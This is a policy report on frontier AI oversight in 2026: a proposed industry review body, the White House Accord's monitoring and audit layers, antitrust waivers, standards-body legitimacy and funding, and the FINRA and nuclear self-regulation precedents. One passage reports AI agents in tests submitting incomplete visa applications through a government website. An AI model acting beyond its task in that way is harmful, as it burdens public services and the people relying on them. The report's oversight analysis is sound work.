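The companies had already founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft to work jointly on safety and industry standards. SAFA would have a more direct role in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up new bodies. SAFA's success will depend on whether it can make a member do something expensive that the member would not have done alone.

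No public report showed that SAFA had begun work by early December 2026, but the companies' target of late 2026 or early 2027 had not yet passed. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August to become Google DeepMind's chair, and planned to spend more time on policy. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he backed principles on responsibility for AI harms at a Buckingham Palace event on 4 December. The principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, so they do not advance the plan for SAFA.

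### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information reported the plan for SAFA, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page, 308-word accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of controls. The original text set no deadlines. The companies agreed to the dates in the table when they met officials on 3 December, according to the White House statement that CNA reported.

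| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff are fixing problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an independent firm assess the controls and the monitoring | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
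| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack show how the layers could help. Monitoring belongs to the first layer. An internal team that sampled recent tests might have noticed that some were not monitored at all. If the team missed the gap or did not report it, an outside auditor could still have found it, and the board committee could then have asked why management had not closed it.

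The internal team can only do this if employees feel safe reporting bad news. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that three researchers, who said in October that OpenAI had fired them, posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is only their side of the dispute, but it is a good reason to let an outside auditor speak to staff without their managers present.

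The accord does not name auditors or specify what they must test. It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The 3 December dates fill one of these gaps, but their order is odd because companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

The accord sets no capability threshold, which is its most important omission for release decisions. An auditor could confirm that a company had correctly rated a model as Critical and applied every safeguard in its framework, without assessing whether those safeguards were strict enough. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually lead to a common threshold, but the accord doesn't require one.

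The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more positive, and welcomes the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licensing scheme. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break these public promises. That may work for a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December, because anyone can check whether the company hired one. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

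Cato also complains that the accord leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. Anthropic made the same complaint in June. The accord adds duties for companies but does nothing to limit another sudden export order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Another of its leaders is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who will therefore advise Trump on oversight while running the agency that might enforce the accord. The group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. SAFA could therefore open before the administration has decided how to treat it.

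Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays a Wall Street Journal account of the charter. The group will review the risks of AI and how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents. It will also recommend how to improve the federal response "under existing authorities", meaning the legal powers agencies already have. If Clayton keeps to that limit, his report is unlikely to propose a body that can block a model from the US market, because such a body would probably need a new law.

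The administration has been friendly to self-regulation. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants the industry to police itself. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* quotes him saying that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility".

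Official permission to form a standards group would change little by itself, since companies can already form one. Official approval would matter more if an agency also supervised the group's rules and could require every frontier developer to follow them. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, thinks self-regulation can be effective, but he argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that safety and public trust also require the companies to work with others, including the government.

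Clayton has been tougher about what happens after an incident. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says Americans want to know that the government is making developers deal with any harms. He was considering mandatory incident reports, and cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

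Compulsory reports would give SAFA, CAISI and any later regulator better evidence for setting thresholds. But they would not stop a release, because developers would file them after the harm or near miss.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Hassabis's plan depends on review changing from voluntary to compulsory, but he gives no date for the change and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If a board that developers influenced made that decision, developers could delay compulsory review indefinitely by continuing to find flaws in the tests.

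The delay would matter because developers can gain by opting out of voluntary review. Suppose four developers each wait 30 days for a review and a fifth does not. The fifth can sell its model a month earlier, and the body learns nothing about the model whose developer was least willing to have it examined. A participating developer also has the strongest reason to leave just after a bad result, when the public most needs it to stay.

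David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that generations of models were now only weeks apart. If a developer released a major model every three months, it would release eight during a two-year voluntary phase.

Supporters reply that nothing stronger was available in 2026. The administration could not agree on its own draft order, Congress had passed no frontier safety law, and Zuckerberg rejected even voluntary coordination across the industry. A voluntary body could at least start collecting results. If a new test is poor, a voluntary trial would also reveal the problem with less harm than a compulsory pass mark, which would block harmless models and officially certify dangerous ones.

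These are good reasons to start with voluntary review, but not to leave the second step without a date. Congress could make review compulsory two years after the body opens, unless an independent panel finds the tests unreliable. Developers would then have a reason to improve the tests they would soon have to pass. President Trump could still veto such a law.

Without legislation from Congress, SAFA's members could still sign a contract not to release a model that fails. The contract could set a large payment for breaking it and have an outside arbitrator settle disputes. Competition law might obstruct an agreement between rivals to withhold products. The contract would also bind only the companies that signed it, which would probably not include Meta.

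## Who sits on AI standards bodies and who pays for them

SAFA's thresholds would affect many people besides the companies that agreed to them. A hospital might wait longer for a useful model, or an attacker might use a model that had passed every test. People who had no part in writing the rules need a good reason to accept them. Political theorists call a body legitimate if it can give people such a reason.

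### Three tests from political theory

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, usually because the people affected elected the decision-makers. Output legitimacy comes from results. In a 2013 article on the European Union, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the procedure between participation and results. Decision-makers earn it by following their own rules, explaining themselves and listening to all sides.

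A threshold for hacking ability, for example, does well on input if someone represented the hospitals and utilities that attackers target. It does well on throughput if outsiders could read and challenge a draft, and on output if it stops dangerous releases without blocking many harmless ones.

Schmidt argued that participation and results can partly make up for each other. For instance, voters can't dismiss central bankers, but most tolerate this while inflation stays low. A fair procedure can't make up for a bad decision, but secrecy or bias can discredit a good one. The NSA's classified threshold has this problem, even if the agency has set it at the right level.

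The results of AI standards are also unusually hard to judge, because nobody can count the attacks that a threshold prevented. A new AI standards body therefore can't expect to win acceptance quickly through its results, and will have to rely more on who takes part and how it makes decisions.

### Six bodies compared

Several organisations already write standards or guidance for AI. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a committee, JTC 21, to write technical standards for the EU's AI Act. SC 42 is its counterpart at the worldwide organisations ISO and IEC.

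| Body | Members | Who votes | Who pays | Who gives final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium (2024, since renamed) | About 280 companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies | Nobody, since members only advise | The US government, with staff time and other help from members | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined in 2024 by Amazon and Meta | A board drawn from member companies | Member companies | The same board |
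| EU Code of Practice (drafted 2024–25) | Nearly 1,000 participants, with 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs | Nobody, since the chairs decided what to include | The European Commission, while participants covered their own time | The Commission and a board of EU member states |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts sent by national standards bodies, plus some consumer, worker and environmental groups | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | National bodies and the experts' employers, with some EU grants | National bodies, after which the Commission decides whether a standard gets legal effect |
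| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, with one vote per participating country | National bodies and the experts' employers | National bodies, by two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against |
| SAFA, as planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders, with wider membership undecided | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though the FINRA model implies industry fees | Not disclosed, with no government oversight planned |

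No existing standards body sets a threshold that can block the release of a frontier model. JTC 21 mainly writes standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems but does not limit what a model can do.

A large membership doesn't guarantee much influence. None of the US consortium's members has a vote, and NIST has since renamed it, changed its scope and called for members. By contrast, a handful of companies fully fund and control the Frontier Model Forum.

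The EU Code involved far more people and still appeared within about ten months of the first meeting. Participants could comment on three published drafts, though the model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Despite this open process with a thousand participants, Meta refused to sign the finished Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

JTC 21 has been slower. After it fell badly behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up the work by letting a small group finish the most delayed drafts and by publishing standards without the usual final vote if an earlier one had gone well. Readers also have to buy most ISO and CEN standards, which is an odd barrier for rules that may determine what counts as safe.

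SAFA's founders seem to know that they need trusted people. According to 李, the candidates they discussed for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano. The working group had not yet contacted some of these people.

Christiano's case shows how small the pool of experts is. He advises CAISI, the government's testing office, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He may be an excellent choice on technical grounds, but a developer that lost a dispute with OpenAI at SAFA would bring up his board seat.

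### What a count of seats can tell us

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a study of JTC 21 called *Bias baked in*. It found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies.

National standards bodies, rather than individual committee members, cast the votes, so Microsoft can't win a vote by sending more engineers. Grouping the members together also hides their different interests. A bank that buys AI systems and a company that sells them want different things from a standard, and a consultant could be working for either.

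The people who draft a standard settle most of its content before anyone votes. Drafting takes years of meetings, which a large company can easily pay an employee to attend but a patients' group usually can't. A large number of company employees on a drafting committee is a good reason to suspect company influence, but to show that companies got what they wanted, a researcher would have to trace whose amendments ended up in the text.

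The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers, recommends as a benchmark that no single interest hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing safety standards. By that rough limit, frontier developers would get at most three seats on a nine-member SAFA committee, and the other six would have to go to people with different interests, such as insurers, hospital security staff and open-weight developers.

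If anyone can join a standards body, companies can pack it with voters to block a rival product. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. One of the steel companies had to pay damages, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote-packing as protected lobbying. Companies could do the same to an AI standards body that sold voting memberships to anyone.

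### Keeping industry money out of the standard

Nguyen and colleagues, in their July 2026 proposal for the Council on Foreign Relations, worry more about who pays for standards bodies than about who sits on them. They compare a developer that pays for its own evaluation to a bank that pays for the credit rating of its bonds. Banks paid rating agencies this way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the arrangement destroyed much of the public's trust in the agencies.

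A board with a majority of public members doesn't fully solve the problem, in their view. Such members can acquire conflicts of interest over time and lose sight of the public's priorities, which the authors call "composition drift". They would instead split the work into three functions and fund them separately:

- **Specification** means defining "safe" and "tested". Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for it.
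- **Infrastructure** means the shared equipment for running tests. Developers would pay for this, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation** means testing the models. Public-interest institutions would do it, perhaps with RAND handling national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology handling civil rights.

Developers would also sign multiyear agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so a company that disliked a result could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

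A five-year funding agreement would remove the most direct threat to an honest evaluator, losing a client over a harsh report. If an evaluator has five clients that pay it equal amounts and can leave at any time, one harsh report may cost it a fifth of its income. Under a five-year agreement, that income is safe until renewal, though the evaluator might start to worry again in the fourth year. A compulsory levy on all developers would work better, because no developer could reduce its payment by complaining.

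*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture may do the job well, but any firm would find it hard to risk $200 million a year over a disputed test.

Neutral funding is also harder to find than the proposal suggests. Government funding would leave the specification body exposed to an administration that wanted to punish one company or help another. Foundations are the main alternative, but many of those interested in AI have links to the industry. The American Conservative complains that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This tie is much weaker than a paying client's,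 but a rule strict enough to exclude it would also exclude many of the donors who might pay for the work.

The proposal that developers pay for shared test equipment and lend engineers to work on it could also bias results. The equipment comes with settings that affect scores, such as the token limit in AISI's simulated network attack. Somebody could choose a low default that makes every model look safer, whoever runs the test. The specification body should control such settings.

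Even with these fixes, independent experts would decide what "safe" means, including how much risk to tolerate. Removing the developers' money takes away a reason to favour them, but it doesn't give the experts any special right to make that choice for everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, which helps, but somebody would have to choose the groups. The design also gives a lot of work to think tanks and non-profits, and all three authors work at think tanks.

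The proposal is still much better than SAFA's reported plan on conflicts of interest. It protects the definition of safety, which developers have the most reason to influence, and makes it harder to cut off evaluators' funding.

Another way to avoid a friendly evaluator is to have rival labs test each other's models before release, as Elon Musk has proposed. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's commercial models for weaknesses, with a promise not to keep the data. Competitors have a strong reason to find faults. However, two companies that test each other repeatedly may learn to be lenient, and customers also have reason to worry when rivals cooperate closely.

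### The antitrust waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wanted them to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and said some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as asking for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

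The companies did not agree on whether they needed a waiver. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without one, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. The plaintiffs cited the executives' public statements as evidence of an agreement to slow down.

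The legal risk depends on what the companies want to do together. Warning each other about a safeguard bypass is probably the safest. Several antitrust experts told The Indian Express that US authorities had already said companies may share cybersecurity information. They also thought existing legal doctrines would allow coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

Agreeing on a common test is riskier but usually lawful, since companies in many industries write standards together. A 2004 US law gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust damages if their process is open and balanced and allows appeals. The law does not protect the companies that take part, so SAFA's members would still carry some risk. SAFA itself might struggle to qualify because, as planned, it has three founders and no settled membership rules.

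An agreement to release models more slowly carries the most legal risk, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly holding back products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Courts might accept safety as a justification, but no company would want to be the first to test that in court.

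Official guidance would help where it is unclear which safety work is lawful. US agencies used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with safe zones for some arrangements, but they withdrew them in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that the FTC and the Justice Department asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had complained that the withdrawal left businesses "in the dark". New guidelines could clarify the law without exempting the companies from anything.

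### The charge of moat digging

Ferguson gave his view of the waiver at Georgetown University on 15 September, the day OpenAI announced its work on a standards body. He did not name Anthropic and said he was speaking personally. Companies that asked for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption alarmed him, he said, because they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He also used the phrase "moat digging", meaning that safety rules could protect the leading labs from competitors.

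His suspicion fits his view of the market. In August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and welcomed signs that competitive models were getting cheaper to build (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). If he is right, customers would lose a lot from an agreement to slow down.

Accounts also differed on how much the companies were asking for. Amodei called the waiver narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for sharing test results would be easy to defend, but one that let the three largest labs decide together when to release products would give them power over customers and smaller rivals, even if they used it responsibly.

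Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes the case for smaller competitors in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He calls the leading labs a cartel and offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

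The rating agencies are the more useful comparison, because SAFA plans to certify auditors. Without published criteria, it could reject an auditor because the founders disliked it, and nobody could prove that was the reason. Published criteria and a right of appeal to an outside body would remove much of that danger.

The critics have commercial interests too. Cohere competes with the companies Gomez accuses, and would presumably benefit from rules that slowed them down without affecting Cohere. Gomez accepts that the risks are real. In Karadeglia and Lord (2026), *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, he argues that the public and government should find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

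### Where open-weight developers stand

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't later limit who uses it. If a standard restricts a dangerous capability to approved users, a company with a closed model can comply by changing its settings, but an open-weight developer would have to remove the capability or not release the model. That may be the right outcome for a model that can take over corporate networks. But the people writing the rule would all be selling closed models, and the rule would burden them much less.

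李 reports that SAFA probably won't assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though its standards could cover them once their models are capable enough. These developers could then be held to benchmarks that their competitors wrote while they were outside SAFA.

aicentral sees the same danger in the White House Accord. Its four layers of control resemble what the large labs already have, and its text allows that the measures may later make sense as law. If Congress copied them, the six signatories would already comply, while open-weight developers and other small competitors would have to build audit teams and board committees from scratch.

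A fixed cost burdens small firms most. Suppose an outside assessment costs $5 million per model. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on each assessment, and a company with $50 million would spend 10%. A standards body could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or a government could pay for small developers, without lowering the safety threshold for anyone.

Open-weight developers have started to organise. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that a separate alliance was writing its own guidelines. Cohere and several large Silicon Valley companies also signed a letter defending open-weight models (BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Rival standards would give open-weight developers a say. They would also let each group choose the standard that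 suited its products, so the groups would do better to share one committee.

The labs deny that they are trying to shut competitors out. Amodei writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that served itself. He prefers a law covering every US frontier developer and sees voluntary cooperation as a way to move faster in the meantime. In reply to the letter, he agreed that open-weight models widen access and strengthen competition.

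In November, Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes broad limits on state laws. This is some evidence that he doesn't just want comfortable rules for Anthropic, since a company that did would probably welcome a single weak federal law. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's own proposal would also exempt most small firms.

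Good motives don't settle who should sit on the committee. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". One can reject that view and still want published minutes, seats for competitors and a government official present when the largest labs discuss release dates. These conditions would be only a small burden on the labs if they are sincere.

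### Tolerated risk as a public choice

Giving competitors seats on a standards body would make it fairer to companies, but would do less for members of the public, such as a patient whose hospital loses its computers in a cyberattack. Demis Hassabis seemed to accept this at the Buckingham Palace event in December. The National quoted him saying that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", although technology executives had helped write the principles he was backing.

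If specialists have no special claim to set the tolerated level of risk, the public needs a way to say what it will accept.

Polls suggest the public wants firmer limits on AI. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters, but the first figure closely matches one from a 2025 Gallup survey. That survey asked about rules for "AI safety and data security" together, so some of the support may come from people who mainly want to protect their personal data.

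A legislature can infer from majorities this large that voters would accept some delay, but not where to set a threshold. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still want her own hospital to have the best model for finding flaws in its network. Few respondents will have considered whether a model that completes an attack in three of ten attempts is too dangerous to sell.

A citizens' panel can go further, because its members have time to hear evidence and debate it. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, set up such a panel in 2002. It had 30 members of the public, who advised on questions such as whether a patient's age should affect priority. Expert committees then assessed individual treatments.

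A similar panel could advise on frontier AI. In the earlier power-grid example, an open release added $50 million a year in expected losses and a restricted release added $10 million. The panel could consider whether wider access was worth the extra $40 million a year in expected losses, and whether its answer would change if the losses fell mostly on people who never used the model. It could also say whether rural hospitals should get a new defensive tool before banks do.

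The panel could not check how those numbers were estimated or judge whether a particular model had reached the threshold. Its members couldn't read the NSA's classified evidence without security clearance. They would also struggle to meet overnight when a developer found a dangerous capability. The panel's advice would depend on who briefed it. Members who heard mostly about new medicines would probably tolerate more risk than members who heard mostly about disabled hospitals, so developers shouldn't write the briefing alone.

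A randomly selected panel could review the tolerated level of risk every year or two and publish its advice. Random selection doesn't give the panel the right to bind everyone else, so elected legislators could adopt the advice or explain in public why they disagreed. A 30-day review of a single model would still need officials or evaluators who could apply that risk limit quickly.

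## What self-regulation in finance, nuclear power and electricity shows

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would pay most of the costs of the body that reviewed their models. In the United States, securities brokers and the companies that run nuclear power plants and electricity grids have for decades funded the bodies that oversee them.

### How FINRA writes a rule

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation whose main predecessor began work in 1939. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. Members pay fees based mainly on their income, staff and trading. Because membership is required, a broker that dislikes a decision can't stop paying without leaving the business. Nguyen and colleagues note that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

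FINRA drafts its own rules and usually consults its members, but most rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes each draft for comment, then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative.

Rule 4111, which deals with brokerages that have bad disciplinary records, took years to go through these steps. FINRA consulted on it in 2019 and filed it with the SEC on 16 November 2020 (FINRA, 2021). The SEC approved it in July 2021, and it took effect in January 2022, according to FINRA's *Protecting Investors from Misconduct*. FINRA then proposed a second rule that would let it mark such firms as "restricted" on BrokerCheck, its public database. Cetera, a network of brokerages, objected that the label would carry "an immediate stigma" and might put firms out of business. FINRA answered the objections and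 kept the proposal, and the SEC approved it.

So an industry-funded body can adopt a rule that some of its members dislike. But the label took effect in June 2023, about four years after the first consultation. If an AI standards body took that long, the models its rules were written for would be out of use by the time the rules took effect.

### The missing "restricted" labels

Each year FINRA counts the complaints, disciplinary cases and similar events at each firm and compares the totals with thresholds for firms of that size. Its staff then check whether the numbers are misleading. A firm that crosses the thresholds for the first time gets one chance to avoid being designated a restricted firm by cutting staff, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34*. FINRA can order a restricted firm to set aside money that it can't freely withdraw, and can limit its business in other ways.

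SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, searched BrokerCheck for firms labelled as restricted. Nine months after the labelling process began, it had found none, according to *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024). Kahn adds that SLCG used public records of complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms to identify at least 13 brokerages that it judged should have received the label in the first year.

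FINRA declined to tell Rozen whether it had designated any firms, and said the process "is ongoing". One innocent explanation for the missing labels is that, as Rozen reported, firms began dismissing brokers with bad records in 2022 to stay below the thresholds, which is partly what the rule was meant to achieve. SLCG also often works for investors who are suing brokers, and it couldn't see FINRA's private discussions with firms. Its list therefore doesn't prove that 13 firms escaped a label they deserved.

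But because FINRA stayed silent, investors could not tell whether the rule was working or FINRA was failing to enforce it. In its 2019 proposal, FINRA had counted 35 firms with unusually high numbers of incidents. Even if the rule persuaded all of them to dismiss their worst brokers, those brokers may have moved to other firms. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but other firms hired many of them.

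PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, had also complained that the rule was too lenient. Its *Comment Letter* objected to capping the required deposit at an amount that would not seriously weaken the firm over the next 12 months. Under that cap, a firm with very little money might not have to set aside enough to pay the customers it had already harmed.

Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to comply. An AI body would find it even harder to set a large enough fine. A $10 million penalty would probably not delay a release that the developer expected to bring in $1 billion.

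### When the SEC overrules FINRA

FINRA can also be too harsh. In *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina recounts how a three-member FINRA panel barred Black, a broker, from the industry for life. FINRA's internal appeal council upheld the ban, and Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019. The SEC lifted the ban in December 2023, partly because FINRA had handed over evidence late. The SEC sent charges back to FINRA, which dropped them in 2025.

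Black had a real right of appeal, but he stayed banned for the four and a half years he waited for a decision. Even an appeal a tenth as long would be almost useless to an AI developer, because a rival's model would probably have overtaken the blocked one by then.

Brokers rarely win such appeals outright. When the SEC cancelled $1.6 million in fines against the brokerage Scottsdale Capital Advisors and its officers, the firm's lawyers called the decision "extremely rare", according to Law360's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*. Such decisions could be rare because FINRA is usually right or because the SEC usually defers to it.

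### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Scottsdale's sister company, Alpine Securities, has argued for years that FINRA is unconstitutional. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, traded without permission and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had broken that order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it began a fast procedure to expel the firm, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

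Alpine had already sued FINRA, and two of its arguments matter for AI. It argued that FINRA's officers enforce federal law, so the president should appoint them and be able to control them. It also argued that, under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private body power over other firms unless a government agency controls how it uses that power.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted part of the second argument. A broker can't do business without belonging to FINRA, so a fast expulsion could destroy a firm before any official had looked at the case. The law firm Carlton Fields' analysis, *Piecing Alpine Together*, explains that FINRA may not expel Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review has passed. One of the three judges would have invalidated FINRA's activities wholesale. FINRA changed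 its rules to comply with the majority's decision.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, and Judge Beryl Howell dismissed what remained of it in April 2026. She held that FINRA is private and that the SEC controls it closely enough. She noted that the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" any FINRA rule (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

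FINRA's position is still uncertain because Alpine plans to appeal. Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* points out that the Justice Department opposed Alpine's petition to the Supreme Court but didn't defend FINRA's structure.

Another question is whether firms that face FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury. Howell said that Alpine had to take that claim directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). In June a different appeals court ruled against a brokerage owner but raised doubts about the lack of juries (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). An October petition asks the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*,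 2026).

SAFA, as planned, wouldn't raise these constitutional questions, because developers would join voluntarily and Congress would have given it no power over anyone. The questions would arise if a body could keep a model off the US market. Refusing a model is less drastic than expelling a broker, since the developer could still sell its other products, but a court might well want an agency to review the refusal before it took effect.

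That would be a problem if the model stayed on sale during the review. Congress could instead let the agency order a short hold when the body recommends one. If the body had 30 days to test a model and the agency had another 10 to decide, the developer would have an answer from a public official within 40 days.

The agency would need to test the model itself, or at least have the expertise to challenge the body's results. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other cases against FINRA, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA's own procedures produced. His work for brokers gives him a reason to criticize FINRA, but an agency that only read an AI body's report would be open to the same criticism.

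### INPO and peer inspection of nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake but recovered in time, and nobody passed a clear warning on to Three Mile Island.

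The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident said the nuclear industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of that year, nuclear utilities had set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread warnings about near misses.

INPO sends a team of inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. The team watches the staff work for around two weeks, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO tells the utility's chief executive the rating but doesn't publish it. The chief executives learn how each other's plants scored at a private annual meeting.

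A bad rating also costs a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. No law requires utilities to join INPO, but every utility that runs a US nuclear plant belongs.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's influence in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every nuclear plant. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to pressure a badly run one. Federal law adds a financial reason, because after a major accident every operator may have to pay more than $150 million per reactor into a shared fund for the victims.

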